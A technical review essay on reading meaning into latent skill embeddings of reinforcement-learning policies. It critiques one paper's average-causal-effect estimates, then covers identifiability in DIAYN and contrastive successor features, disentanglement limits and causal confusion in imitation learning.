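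It would be easier to skip the expansion. The experimenter already has to run the policy many times at each value of a to average out the noise. In each rollout, the other three coordinates could be set to a fresh draw from the encoder's distribution instead of to their means. The average return would then be an unbiased estimate of the interventional expectation with the same number of rollouts, though somewhat noisier because fresh draws make the returns more variable. The expansion was meant to save passes through a large dataset, but it saves nothing here because each rollout takes the same amount of computation whichever embedding it uses.

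The shortcut can also be badly wrong. Suppose the return is z₁z₂², where z₂ follows a standard normal distribution whatever the value of z₁. Setting z₁ to a gives an average return of a × E[z₂²] = a. The second-order formula also gives a, because the return at the mean is 0, the second derivative with respect to z₂ is 2a, and half of that times a variance of 1 is a. The first-order estimate is the return at z₂ = 0, which is 0 for every a, so z₁ would appear to have no effect even though its average effect is large.

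When positive and negative effects cancel, the true average effect is itself 0. Here it is large and the estimate misses it.

### Which mean, and whether it belongs to any task

The error in the first-order estimate depends on how widely the embeddings spread around the mean. In the example, if z₂ had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the true average would be 1.04a and the estimate a, an error of 4%. Kumar and colleagues cap the encoder's standard deviation at 0.2 in all three environments. If μ is the mean embedding for the task under test, the variance of each coordinate is therefore at most 0.04. Ignoring curvature in that coordinate then changes the estimate by at most 0.02 times the second derivative, which would usually be tolerable.

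If μ is the mean over all tasks, however, the estimate is much less trustworthy. Suppose two tasks have embeddings centred on −1 and 1 in some coordinate, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The pooled variance is 1.04, which is 26 times the variance within each task. At the pooled mean of 0, the policy would be running on an embedding that belongs to neither task, because 0 is five standard deviations from either centre, where each task's density is about 270,000 times lower than at its centre.

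Kumar and colleagues define μ only as "the mean of the input vectors" when the coordinate equals a, which could refer to a single task's mean or a mean pooled across tasks. The difference affects how to interpret every curve they report. If μ is a task's own mean, a curve shows how the policy responds when one coordinate departs from its usual value, whereas if μ is pooled, it shows the response to an average across tasks that the policy may never have received as input.

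They also assume that the coordinates are independent, on the grounds that the learned features are "time-agnostic". The embedding is constant during a rollout, so one coordinate cannot alter another within it, but the coordinates can still vary together across rollouts. For example, if one task's embeddings are centred on (1, 1) and another's on (−1, −1), the two coordinates have a correlation of about 0.96 over the pooled rollouts, even if they are independent within each task.

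The first-order estimate doesn't require the coordinates to be independent, because it uses only the means of the other coordinates, and overwriting one coordinate doesn't change those means. But assuming independence makes the discarded covariance terms seem unimportant, and it makes a combination such as z₁ = 1 with z₂ = −1 seem ordinary even though no task produces it.

Computing the baseline also requires choosing a distribution over the coordinate's values. Chattopadhyay and colleagues average over the interval between an input's lowest and highest values, but a Gaussian coordinate is unbounded. They allow another distribution of interventions if one is known, and for an embedding the encoder's distribution is an obvious candidate. Kumar and colleagues write the baseline as an expectation over the coordinate without naming a distribution, so the zero line of their curves is not exactly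 defined. They acknowledge that their approximation "may be rough".

### The importance score

To compare the four coordinates, Kumar and colleagues reduce each curve to a single score of average importance. The formula they print is

importance(zᵢ) = E_a | E[R | do(zᵢ = a)] |,

which lacks the baseline. Consider a task in which the return is −100 whatever the embedding. No coordinate has any effect, but by this formula each one scores 100.

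The formula is also insensitive to real effects when returns are always negative. Suppose that changing z₁ varies the average return uniformly from −110 to −90. The average of the absolute values is again 100, so z₁ gets the same score as a coordinate that does nothing. Subtracting the baseline of −100 first would give z₁ a score of 5 and the inert coordinate a score of 0.

The omission is probably a notation error. Kumar and colleagues describe the score as the L1-norm (the average absolute size) of the causal attribution, which they have just defined with the baseline subtracted. Their results support this explanation, but only weakly. In one environment z₂ consistently appears unimportant. The printed formula could produce that result only if returns were close to 0 whenever the experimenter varied z₂ alone, which is possible because rewards in that environment are sparse. Anyone reusing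 the scores would do well to check whether the released code subtracts the baseline.

They then normalise the scores, which makes the charts easier to read but hides the size of the effects. If the normalisation divides each score by the total, a coordinate that changes the return by 50 will score 1 when the other three have no effect, and so will a coordinate that changes it by 0.5.

Noise makes this worse because an absolute value cannot be negative. If a coordinate has no effect and its estimated effects have normally distributed errors, its expected score is about 0.8 times their standard error. Four coordinates with no effect and similar noise will each get around a quarter of the total after normalisation, and random differences between them can look like a ranking. Interpreting the scores therefore requires the unnormalised curves and some measure of their error.

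### Two tests in three environments

Kumar and colleagues computed the effects for ATE-PPO policies with four latent coordinates and reported normalised importance over five random seeds. They used three environments:

- In PointMass, four goals surround the agent's starting point (top, right, bottom and left), and rewards are sparse.
- In 2-D navigation, the agent starts at (0, 0) and loses reward at every step equal to its distance from the goal. The three goals are at (1, 0), (0.6, 1) and (0.6, −1). A corridor at the start keeps its vertical position between −0.2 and 0.2, so it can't turn towards the upper or lower goal until it has come out.
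- MT5 consists of five tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm manipulation. They are pushing an object, opening and closing a window, and opening and closing a drawer. The researchers chose them because they all involve some kind of pushing.

In the first two environments, they also ran an "input perturbation test". They started with the embedding for a given goal, varied one coordinate while holding the others fixed, and plotted the agent's path. The table compares their interpretations of the two tests.

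| Environment | Effect on the return (ACE) | Effect on the path |
|---|---|---|
| PointMass | z1 essential; z2 close to 0; z3 and z4 similar | z1 and z3 strong; z2 little or none; z4 similar to z3 |
| 2-D navigation | z1 essential; z2 close to 0; z3 and z4 similar | z1 and z2 little or none; z3 steers to the top and right goals; z4 steers to the bottom goal |
| MT5 | z2 close to 0; z1 matters for closing; z2 and z3 matter for opening | Not tested |

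### PointMass: agreement between the tests

In PointMass the tests agree. The path test also suggests how the embedding might encode the goals. Kumar and colleagues think that z1 separates the top and left goals from the bottom and right ones, while z3 separates top and right from bottom and left. The two coordinates would then together identify the goal. The signs below are arbitrary, but the pattern follows from this interpretation.

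| Goal | z1 | z3 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | + | + |
| Left | + | − |
| Right | − | + |
| Bottom | − | − |

If this is right, the effect of z1 depends on z3. Switching z1 from positive to negative redirects the agent from the top goal to the right one when z3 is positive, and from the left goal to the bottom one when z3 is negative. So z1 matters a great deal for reaching the top goal if z3 is positive, but hardly at all if z3 is negative, because the agent then misses the top goal whatever the sign of z1.

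The result could also depend on which mean is used. With z3 at its pooled mean, near 0, a positive z1 might send the agent between the top and left goals, and a negative z1 might send it between the right and bottom goals. A sparse reward would be zero in both places, so z1 would appear to have no effect on any task. Since Kumar and colleagues found a large effect for z1, either they used each task's own mean or the policy sends the agent to a specific goal even for intermediate embeddings.

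The researchers suggest that z2 might have had no effect because it is unnecessary, or because it represents a basic skill that every task uses. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the path test. If every task relied on z2, changing it should disrupt behaviour in all of them, but the paths hardly changed. The test could miss a basic skill only if the researchers varied z2 too little to disturb it.

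The claim that z2 is "consistently" unimportant over five seeds is also puzzling. The encoder's four output coordinates are interchangeable before training, so if five separately trained policies each had one inert coordinate, the chance that it would be the same one every time is 1 in 256. The seeds may instead be repeated evaluations of one trained policy, in which case the result applies only to that policy. If they are separate training runs, averaging the score of z2 across them makes little sense, since z2 in one run need not correspond to z2 in another. It would be better to rank the coordinates by importance within each run and then count how many are inert.

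Kumar and colleagues conclude that their policy learns only the minimum number of skills that the task requires, even with spare capacity, but their evidence is weak. They report that z1, z3 and z4 all affect the behaviour, yet two binary coordinates are enough to distinguish four goals, and a single continuous coordinate could in principle encode all four. They also computed the effects only for ATE-PPO, so they have no evidence that adversarial training contributed to the coordinate going unused.

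The learning curves show higher returns for ATE-PPO than for TE-PPO in PointMass, but the two methods were also run with different settings. ATE-PPO had four latent coordinates, compared with two for TE-PPO. Its protagonist phase also used a learning rate ten times higher (10⁻³ against 10⁻⁴) and mini-batches twice the size. Any of these differences could account for some of the gap.

In PointMass, changing z2 makes little difference in the policy or policies tested, while changing z1 or z3 makes a large one. The path test supports this finding without relying on the Taylor expansion, the baseline or the normalisation.

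### 2-D navigation: a conflict over z1

In 2-D navigation, z1 is an essential feature according to the discussion of the ACE curves, but it had no significant effect on the agent's behaviour in the path test.

In this environment the path determines the return, since the reward at every step is minus the distance to the goal. If changing z1 doesn't change the path, it can't change the return either. The reverse doesn't hold, because two different paths can have the same total reward. The two tests could still disagree if they held the other coordinates at different values. The path test used the embedding of a particular goal, and if the ACE curves used a pooled mean, z1 might matter only there. The tests might also have covered different ranges of z1, or the ACE estimates might have been too noisy to trust.

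A simpler explanation is a copying error. The paragraph about the 2-D navigation curves repeats the PointMass paragraph word for word, including the statement that z3 and z4 have similar effects. The path test in 2-D navigation also contradicts that statement. It found that z3 steers the agent to the top and right goals, and that only z4 steers it to the bottom one. The descriptions of the path test are better evidence than the repeated paragraph because they refer to the goals of this environment, and they give no reason to think that z1 matters.

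The path test also showed that z4 overrides z3 when the goal is at the bottom, so the influence of z3 depends on the value of z4. A single averaged curve for z3 would mix cases where z3 steers the agent with cases where z4 overrides it. Varying z3 and z4 together over a grid would show the whole interaction. With nine values of each, the grid needs 81 embeddings per goal, a modest number for such a simple simulator.

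Kumar and colleagues report a lot of noise and overlap in the ACE curves for two of the three goals. They attribute this to the corridor, which the agent must leave before it diverges from its initial path, and they suggest that the third goal has cleaner curves because it requires no turn. This is plausible, because a small difference in when the agent turns could change the return considerably. But a curve can also look irregular because the experimenter averaged too few rollouts. Rerunning the same embeddings with new random seeds would distinguish these explanations, since only a real irregularity would recur at the same coordinate value.

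ATE-PPO had an average return of −102.39 (± 44.44) over five seeds, against −170.03 (± 47.98) for TE-PPO. If the ± figures are standard deviations between seeds, the difference of 67.64 is about 2.3 standard errors, right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If they are standard errors, the difference is only about one standard error. Both methods had four latent coordinates, but their learning rates and mini-batch sizes again differed.

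### MT5: near-zero effects at the floor

The improvement is clearer in MT5, where ATE-PPO succeeded in 41% of attempts (± 8 points) and TE-PPO in 20% (± 1 point). Some runs of ATE-PPO reached 60%. A policy that always succeeded at one of the five tasks and never at the other four would average 20%, so it is hard to tell from the averages alone which tasks either policy had learned.

The ACE curves for ATE-PPO are roughly flat at 0 for every coordinate in two tasks, pushing and opening the drawer. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the model prioritising learning the other tasks. If so, the flat curves reflect a floor effect. When a policy fails regardless of its embedding, its return is about equally low every time, so no coordinate can appear to lower it further. If the success rate was close to 0 in both tasks, the overall average of 41% would mean an average of about 68% across the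 other three.

A floor effect changes what a near-zero estimate means. In PointMass, a flat curve for z2 alongside steep curves for other coordinates suggests that the policy makes little use of z2. In the pushing task, every curve is flat, most likely because the policy never learned to push. The estimates do not show which coordinates a competent policy would use for pushing, or which ones this policy would use after more training.

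The flat curves show only that no change to a single coordinate from the mean embedding was enough to make the policy succeed. If some value of a coordinate had rescued the task, its curve would have risen there. Changing two coordinates at once might have been enough.

The estimator could also create a floor effect. If μ is a pooled mean, the policy might fail at a task with every embedding the experimenter tried but succeed with the one the encoder supplies. Reporting each task's success rate with the encoder's embedding would help show whether this happened. A low rate would suggest that the policy had not learned the task, while a high rate would suggest either that the estimator created the floor or that the task is so easy that the policy succeeds with any embedding, which is a ceiling effect.

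Kumar and colleagues contradict themselves about z2 in MT5. They first describe it as an auxiliary variable with an ACE close to 0, then say that z2 and z3 are significant in tasks that involve opening. The first statement repeats a sentence from the discussions of PointMass and 2-D navigation, so it may be another copying error. z2 may also have a small effect on average and a larger one in a single task.

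The evidence that z2 and z3 matter for opening comes only from the window task, because the drawer, the only other opening task in the set, has flat curves. With one task, we can't distinguish a coordinate for opening from a coordinate for windows, or for whatever direction of movement the window needs. The claim that z1 matters for closing is somewhat stronger because it can draw on both the window and the drawer, though Kumar and colleagues report noise and overlap in these curves too.

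They did not repeat the path test in MT5, saying that the observations and actions are too complex for a simple visualisation. A few summary measurements would be enough, though a full picture of the arm's movement would be hard to read. For each value of z1, an experimenter could record how far the drawer or window moved, in which direction, and whether the gripper touched it. If z1 controlled closing, changing it should change the direction of movement in both tasks. If z1 only affected how accurately the arm reached the handle, changing it would change how often the gripper made contact. The return would fall in either case, so the ACE can't distinguish between them.

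### The volume of the embedding space

Kumar and colleagues also measured how widely the embeddings spread. They treated the embedding vectors as the edges of a parallelotope, a parallelogram generalised to more dimensions, and called its squared volume the "embedding efficiency". The squared volume is det(AAᵀ), where A is the matrix with one embedding vector per row. They took a larger volume as a sign of more diverse and efficient skills.

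| Environment | TE-PPO | ATE-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PointMass | 5.88 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.87 × 10⁻² |
| 2-D navigation | 0.197 | 0.813 |
| MT5 | 4.99 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8.95 × 10⁻⁸ |

Two of these comparisons are invalid if each task supplies one vector, which is the natural reading. A set of vectors can enclose a volume only if the space has at least as many dimensions as there are vectors. Three vectors on a flat sheet of paper, for instance, enclose no three-dimensional volume. TE-PPO had two latent coordinates for the four goals in PointMass, so its volume had to be 0 whatever it learned, and the reported 5.88 × 10⁻¹⁵ looks like rounding error. MT5 has five tasks and four coordinates, so both volumes should be exactly 0, and ATE-PPO's apparent advantage there, a factor of more than 100 million, would also be due to rounding error.

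The comparison in 2-D navigation is valid, with three tasks and four coordinates, but the volume depends on the scale of the embedding. Multiplying every coordinate by 1.27 multiplies the squared volume of three vectors by 1.27⁶, or about 4.2, which is enough to account for the whole difference between the methods. A policy could undo this rescaling in its first layer and behave exactly as before, and Kumar and colleagues note that rescaling a latent feature loses no information. So it makes sense to compare something that rescaling doesn't affect, such as how reliably one can identify a task from its embedding.

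### From coordinates to new tasks

Kumar and colleagues measured the coordinates partly because they hoped that insight into the learned skills would make it easier to reuse those skills in unfamiliar tasks. They tested transfer by training the MT5 policies for ten more epochs on each of four new tasks. The table gives the average returns over five seeds.

| New task | TE-PPO | ATE-PPO |
|---|---|---|
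| Push an object past a wall | 2.54 ± 0.02 | 2.69 ± 0.18 |
| Press a button on a coffee machine | 37.21 ± 0.82 | 80.91 ± 2.80 |
| Push an object backwards | 0.85 ± 0.01 | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| Turn on a tap | 474.41 ± 269.73 | 584.29 ± 237.43 |

ATE-PPO had the higher average on all four tasks, by a mean of 38.44. The tap task accounts for 71% of that margin, but the difference between the methods on that task is less than half the spread within either method. ATE-PPO shows a clear advantage only on the coffee machine task.

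The experiment compares whole policies after further training and does not use the coordinate measurements. To test whether the measurements are useful in practice, one could keep the policy's weights fixed and search for a good embedding for the new task by varying only the coordinates with the largest measured effects. A second search, with the same number of rollouts, would vary the same number of randomly chosen coordinates. If the measurements identify reusable skills, the first search should reach a higher return. The coffee machine would be a good place to start, but the two pushing tasks would be poor choices because their ACE curves were flat from the start.

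## Whether a learned skill vector has meaningful coordinates

Kumar and colleagues ranked the four coordinates of their robot policy's embedding by each one's effect on the return. Such a ranking is informative only if the choice of coordinates is not arbitrary. Whether it is arbitrary is easiest to study in systems that learn skills without a task reward, because their training objectives are simple enough to analyse mathematically.

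### Rewarding behaviour that reveals the skill

In the design of Hausman and colleagues, the policy earns a small bonus when an inference network can recognise the embedding from the robot's behaviour. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, removed the task reward and made recognition the main goal. Their method, DIAYN, trains two networks together:

- The policy receives a skill z, which the algorithm picks at random from a fixed list at the start of each episode, and keeps it until the episode ends.
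- The discriminator takes each state the agent visits and puts out a probability for every skill on the list. It trains on the visited states to improve these guesses.

At every step the policy's reward is

log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q is the discriminator's probability for the true skill and p is the probability with which the algorithm picked it. With 50 equally likely skills, a certain and correct guess is worth log 50, or about 3.9, and a guess at chance level is worth 0. The average of this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skill and state, so researchers call the approach mutual information skill learning.

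A separate bonus rewards random actions. Skills that act randomly are recognisable only if they occupy well-separated parts of the environment, so the two terms together favour skills that are far apart. Eysenbach and colleagues keep the probability of each skill fixed. When they let the algorithm learn these probabilities, the effective number of skills fell by a factor of ten.

DIAYN learned skills that made a simulated cheetah run forwards, run backwards and do flips. Some of its skills scored well on benchmark tasks even though DIAYN had never received the rewards for those tasks, while others, such as falling over, were useless. Eysenbach and colleagues call any policy with a fixed z a skill if it changes the environment's state in a consistent way, which is a much weaker requirement than performing a task well.

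### Different skills with the same return

Several DIAYN skills can solve the same task in different ways. On a task that rewards keeping a pole upright on a moving cart, some skills balanced the pole at different points along the track, while others rocked back and forth with different periods and amplitudes. All of them kept the pole up, so switching between them would have an average effect of about 0 on the return. The cheetah's skills for running in place, flopping on its nose and doing backflips all earned around −100 on the standard benchmark, so an experimenter who measured only the return would find almost no difference between them.

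The training objective doesn't fully determine which skills the policy learns, either. Eysenbach and colleagues analysed a square grid with two skills. One solution keeps the first skill in the top half and the second in the bottom half. Dividing the grid into left and right halves scores exactly as well, and so does swapping the two labels. A continuous skill vector has far more equivalent versions, and its coordinates are easier to mistake for meaningful measurements than the number of a skill on a list.

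### The same policy in rotated coordinates

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, u₁ and u₂, which are independent standard normal variables, and the return equals u₁. Setting u₁ to a makes the average return a, while setting u₂ to a leaves it at 0. The baseline is 0, so the average causal effect is a for u₁ and 0 for u₂.

Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

v₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and v₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2.

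The new coordinates are also independent standard normals. The policy network can undo the rotation in its first layer, just as it can undo a rescaling, so its behaviour is the same. But adding the two equations gives u₁ = (v₁ + v₂)/√2, so the return now depends on both coordinates. If the experimenter sets v₁ to a, v₂ still averages 0, and the average return is a/√2. Setting v₂ to a instead gives the same average return.

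Other angles divide the effect differently.

| Rotation | Effect of setting the first coordinate to a | Effect of setting the second coordinate to a |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | a | 0 |
| 30° | 0.87a | 0.50a |
| 45° | 0.71a | 0.71a |
| 90° | 0 | a |

One analyst would report that only the first coordinate affects the return, while another who rotated the axes by 45 degrees would report that both coordinates matter equally in the same policy. The rotation would also change each coordinate's share of the variance in return, from 100% and 0% to 50% each.

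Both analysts' estimates are correct because they describe different interventions. Setting v₁ fixes the difference between u₁ and u₂ and lets their sum vary, whereas setting u₁ lets only u₂ vary. Neither estimate justifies concluding that the policy has one skill or two. In both versions the return depends on a single direction in the embedding space, and the rotation changes only whether that direction lies along an axis. A coordinate with no effect can therefore show that the policy doesn't use one direction, but effects for every coordinate don't show that the policy needs them all.

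We can't choose the axes by maximising mutual information. Since u and v determine each other, an observer who can work out one from the agent's behaviour can also work out the other, so both have the same mutual information with that behaviour.

### Effects that survive relabelling

The effect of setting the whole embedding has no such problem. Let v = h(u), where h is any invertible function, and let the relabelled policy recover u from v before acting. Giving this policy h(a) produces the same behaviour as giving the original policy a, so

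E[R | do(v = h(a))] = E[R | do(u = a)].

The difference in return between two whole embeddings is therefore a property of the policy. A baseline averaged over the policy's own distribution of embeddings also does not change under h, because h transforms that distribution together with the embeddings, but a baseline averaged uniformly over each coordinate's range may change.

Some directions also keep their meaning if h is linear. One example is the step from the mean embedding of a pushing task to the mean embedding of a lifting task. A linear relabelling transforms both means and the step between them in the same way, so adding half of that step to an embedding has the same effect in either set of coordinates. An experimenter can therefore test what happens as the embedding moves from pushing towards lifting without assuming that any single coordinate is meaningful.

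### Contrastive successor features

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, developed contrastive successor features (CSF), a method with continuous skill vectors. The skill z is a vector of length 1 in d dimensions, with every direction equally likely. An encoder φ turns each observation o into d features, and one step of the policy changes these features from φ(o) to φ(o′).

CSF compares this change with z through their inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. For a given size of change, the inner product is largest when the features move in the direction of z. It has two uses:

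- The critic, which plays the part of DIAYN's discriminator, gives each equally likely skill a probability proportional to exp[(φ(o′) − φ(o))·z].
- The policy's reward is (φ(o′) − φ(o))·z itself, so a skill that points along the first feature axis pays the policy for increasing the first feature.

The encoder maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and steps,

E[(φ(o′) − φ(o))·z] − E[log E exp((φ(o′) − φ(o))·z′)],

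where z′ is a skill picked at random. The first term rewards agreement with the skill that produced the step, and the second penalises agreement with skills in general. On six control tasks, CSF performed about as well as METRA, a leading earlier method with more moving parts.

### What the theorem assumes

Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether CSF's features recover the true state of the environment. Their example is a robot that explores a maze with only a camera, and whose features might or might not capture its position and orientation. The underlying concept is identifiability: a hidden quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions fix it up to a stated class of transformations. Reizinger and colleagues prove that CSF identifies the state up to a linear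 transformation. If s is the true state before a step and s′ the state after it, then

φ(o′) − φ(o) = A(s′ − s),

with the same matrix A everywhere. The proof has several conditions:

- There are enough different skills that any point in the d-dimensional space is a weighted sum of them, with weights that add up to 1. This takes at least d + 1 skills.
- Every state change has length 1. Under skill z it follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. The density is proportional to exp[κ z·(s′ − s)], so it peaks at z, and a larger κ makes it narrower.
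- Over all skills together, state changes are equally likely in every direction.
- The policy is diverse, meaning that an ideal observer could infer the skill from the state change.
- The critic uses the inner product, and training reaches the best possible value of its objective.
- Different states always produce different observations. A maze with two identical-looking corridors would break this condition.

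A short calculation for a fixed set of equally likely skills shows why most of these matter. At the optimum, the critic's probabilities equal the true ones. For any two skills zᵢ and zⱼ, the log ratio of their probabilities is (φ(o′) − φ(o))·(zᵢ − zⱼ) for the critic and κ(s′ − s)·(zᵢ − zⱼ) for the von Mises-Fisher distribution. These must be equal for every pair. With enough skills, the differences zᵢ − zⱼ span the skill space, so the only solution is φ(o′) − φ(o) = κ(s′ − s).

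This also fixes the axes, but only because the second condition puts the peak exactly at z. Training doesn't tie z to the physical axes in this way. One policy might respond to z = (1, 0) by moving an agent east, and another by moving it north-east. If the peak is at Mz, where M is a rotation, the same steps give φ(o′) − φ(o) = κMᵀ(s′ − s), and each feature can mix several physical coordinates. Both policies get the same training reward, because rotating the features and the skills together leaves every inner product unchanged.

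*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) gives the general result for classifiers that also learn the vectors that represent the classes. If those vectors must have length 1 and the features are unconstrained, the learned features match the true latent variables up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale. Without the length restriction, the features can differ from the true variables by any invertible linear map.

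Some of the conditions are doubtful for a real robot. Taken strictly, the diversity condition contradicts the von Mises-Fisher condition. Under the latter, every skill can produce every state change, so no observer could be certain which skill was at work. The calculation above needs only the weaker requirement that different skills produce different distributions. Reizinger and colleagues prove that a policy with uniformly random actions doesn't meet even this requirement, because its behaviour doesn't depend on z. DIAYN's bonus for random actions pushes the policy toward this case, and Eysenbach and colleagues found that too large a bonus made skills hard to tell apart.

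The evidence for the two conditions on the distribution of state changes is indirect. Reizinger and colleagues cite measurements by Zheng and colleagues in which changes in the learned features were roughly von Mises-Fisher for each skill and uniform overall. But the conditions concern the true state, and the features can stand in for it only if they already match it up to a rotation and a scale. In a walking robot, position changes according to velocity and the joints move together, so state changes are unlikely to be equally common in every direction.

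### How well the features matched the state

Reizinger and colleagues trained CSF on simulated robots from MuJoCo and DeepMind Control, two standard sets of environments where the true state is available. They fitted a linear map from the features to the state and reported R², the share of the state's variance that the fit explains. In Half Cheetah and Ant, R² was around 0.9 or higher for both the features and their changes. It was also high for Quadruped, a four-legged robot, when the encoder received the state directly. When the encoder received camera images instead, R² was still high for the features but only moderate for their changes.

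The experiment with images is the most informative, because an encoder that receives the state can score a perfect 1 by passing it through unchanged. The researchers added skip connections to the encoder, which make this easier. They point out that a high score wasn't guaranteed, since an encoder could have discarded part of the state and still done well on the training objective. An untrained encoder with the same skip connections would be a useful comparison. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues ran a similar check on image classifiers and found that even untrained networks allowed a linear readout of some properties, such as brightness.

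Their simulations also show that recovery is harder with more latents when the encoder can't copy them directly from its input. A neural network scrambled the true latents, which otherwise satisfied the theorem's conditions, and a classifier was used to recover them. R² fell from 99.8% with 5 latents to 82.1% with 20. The Ant has 29 state variables, so its higher score is probably largely due to the encoder's direct access to the state.

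For images, the moderate score for feature changes is a little awkward, because the theorem identifies changes most directly. Changes are also harder to predict, because consecutive states are usually close together and an error that is small relative to the whole range of states can be large relative to one step.

The researchers then varied the number of skills in the Ant environment from 3 to 500, keeping each set fixed during training. Small sets led to a lower R² and a policy that visited fewer states, as the first condition suggests. Large fixed sets gave high scores, so fresh sampling from every direction isn't essential.

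When the skill space had fewer than 29 features, they could not linearly encode the whole state, and R² fell. The best of the sampled skills still earned good returns on a task not used in training, and using fewer features could improve those returns, although performance also had a local peak at 29. A skill space can therefore be useful for earning reward even if its features identify only part of the state.

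Individual features may not be meaningful even when R² is high, because mixing the features with any invertible linear map leaves R² unchanged. Each of the 29 features could combine position, joint angles and speeds, and R² could still be perfect. A skill rewards the policy for moving the features in one direction, so setting z₁ alone could reward it for changing all of these at once. Even if a feature matched a state variable, such as a drawer's position, the corresponding coordinate of z might not be a skill for opening drawers, because the policy might be able to move the drawer only by accident or only from certain starting positions.

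### Why data alone cannot fix the axes

The rotation problem is older than skill learning. A representation is disentangled if each underlying factor, such as an object's position or colour, affects its own coordinate. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled observations alone. For any two or more independent factors, infinitely many invertible transformations make every new coordinate depend on every old one but leave the overall distribution unchanged. A model built on the new coordinates produces the same images with the same probabilities, so even unlimited data can't identify the original coordinates.

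For normal distributions, the 45-degree rotation is one such transformation. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would alter, such as uniform ones. For a uniform distribution, one such transformation converts each coordinate into a normal one, rotates, and converts back.

CSF has more information than the theorem assumes, because its critic is given the skill that produced each step. Reizinger and colleagues use this information to rule out nonlinear distortions, but they cannot rule out linear ones, including the rotations that make the effect measured for any single coordinate arbitrary.

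In practice, a method may favour certain axes because of its architecture or its noise. Locatello and colleagues tested how much this helps by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds per setting. A follow-up paper, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), reports that the choice of training objective explained only 37% of the variation in the results. A good run with bad settings could easily beat a bad run with the best settings. Choosing settings that had worked on another dataset beat a random choice only 59.3% of the time, and the training metrics were little help in identifying which runs had succeeded.

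These results are a reason for caution about the handwritten-digit experiment by Chattopadhyay and colleagues. In the model they trained, one latent controlled rotation and another controlled scale, but another training run might have produced latents that mix rotation and scale.

### Assumptions and labels that can fix the axes

Stronger assumptions about the latents can rule out rotations. Suppose u₁ and u₂ are independent with mean 0 under every skill, and that one skill gives them standard deviations of 2 and 1 while another gives them 1 and 2. After a 45-degree rotation, the coordinates have a correlation of 0.6 under the first skill and −0.6 under the second. Any linear mixing of u₁ and u₂ leaves the new coordinates correlated under at least one skill, so requiring independence recovers the original axes, apart from their order, sign and scale. More generally, Reizinger, Bizeul and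 colleagues describe how a related method, time-contrastive learning, identifies latents up to a separate transformation of each one if the distributions are sufficiently rich. The von Mises-Fisher distribution is too simple for this because skills change only its centre. Sparse autoencoders rely on a different assumption, that only a few directions are active at a time.

Designers can also build in structure by hand. Eysenbach and colleagues gave the discriminator only the position of a simulated ant's centre of mass, so that skills had to differ in where the ant went, and performance on a navigation task improved. With a continuous z, this would restrict the skills to movement across the floor but would not fix the directions of z's axes. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* splits a four-legged robot's state into factors and assigns a separate skill-learning method to each. This factoring and assumptions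 about the body's symmetry together produced interpretable behaviours, and the skills transferred to a real robot without further training.

Labels are the most direct solution, and Locatello and colleagues recommend using a small number of them or some weaker form of supervision. CSF would need few labels if the theorem's conditions held. Without noise, 29 independent state changes would be enough to work out A for the Ant. Raising only the i-th state variable changes the features by the i-th column of A, so the skill to try is the unit vector along that column. The experimenter should then run the policy with that skill and check which state variables change, because an ant can't travel forwards without also moving its legs.

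## Learning from reward which latents an imitation policy should use

The latents in a skill embedding specify what a policy should do, but latents can also describe what a policy observes. For example, an encoder might compress a camera image of a road into numbers, some representing a pedestrian and others the dashboard lights. An experimenter can then hide a latent from the policy, instead of setting its value, and measure the change in return. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) used this approach to correct policies that had misidentified the causes of an expert's actions.

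### How an accurate copy can fail

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a network to predict an expert's recorded action from each recorded observation. De Haan and colleagues describe a car whose camera sees both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so a network can predict the driver's actions accurately by braking whenever the light is on. When this network drives, it never starts braking, because the light it relies on comes on only after it brakes. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered has to use the road, and it drives well.

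Researchers call this failure causal confusion. The light and the driver's action share a cause in the preceding moment, so this is another case of confounding. Held-out recordings don't expose the problem because the correlation holds in every recording of the expert and breaks only when the policy drives. De Haan and colleagues point to driving experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which a network that also received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one without them. But the network with past positions drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

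Statistical tests on the recordings do little to identify which variable misleads the policy. A standard test checks whether a variable adds information about the expert's action beyond what the previous observation and action provide. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, after adding the previous action to its observed position and velocity. The expert acts on position and velocity, but each added less than 0.02 bits because the previous observation and action already determine them. The test estimated that the previous action added 0.027 bits. The true value is 0 because the test already takes that action as given, so the estimation error was larger than either real signal.

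### One policy for every mask

De Haan and colleagues therefore let the policy act and use its return as evidence. Their method has three stages:

- A variational autoencoder compresses each image into n latents, x₁ to xₙ. It trains on images from both expert and random play.
- A single policy learns to imitate the expert under random masks. A mask G is a list of n zeros and ones, and a zero hides the matching latent. The policy is π_G(x) = f(x ⊙ G, G), where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. It receives G as well, so it can tell a hidden latent from one whose value is 0.
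- The policy runs in its environment under one mask per rollout, and a regression relates the returns to the masks.

With 30 latents there are about a billion masks, far too many to test one by one. The regression assumes that each visible latent adds a fixed amount to the return:

R(G) ≈ b + w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ.

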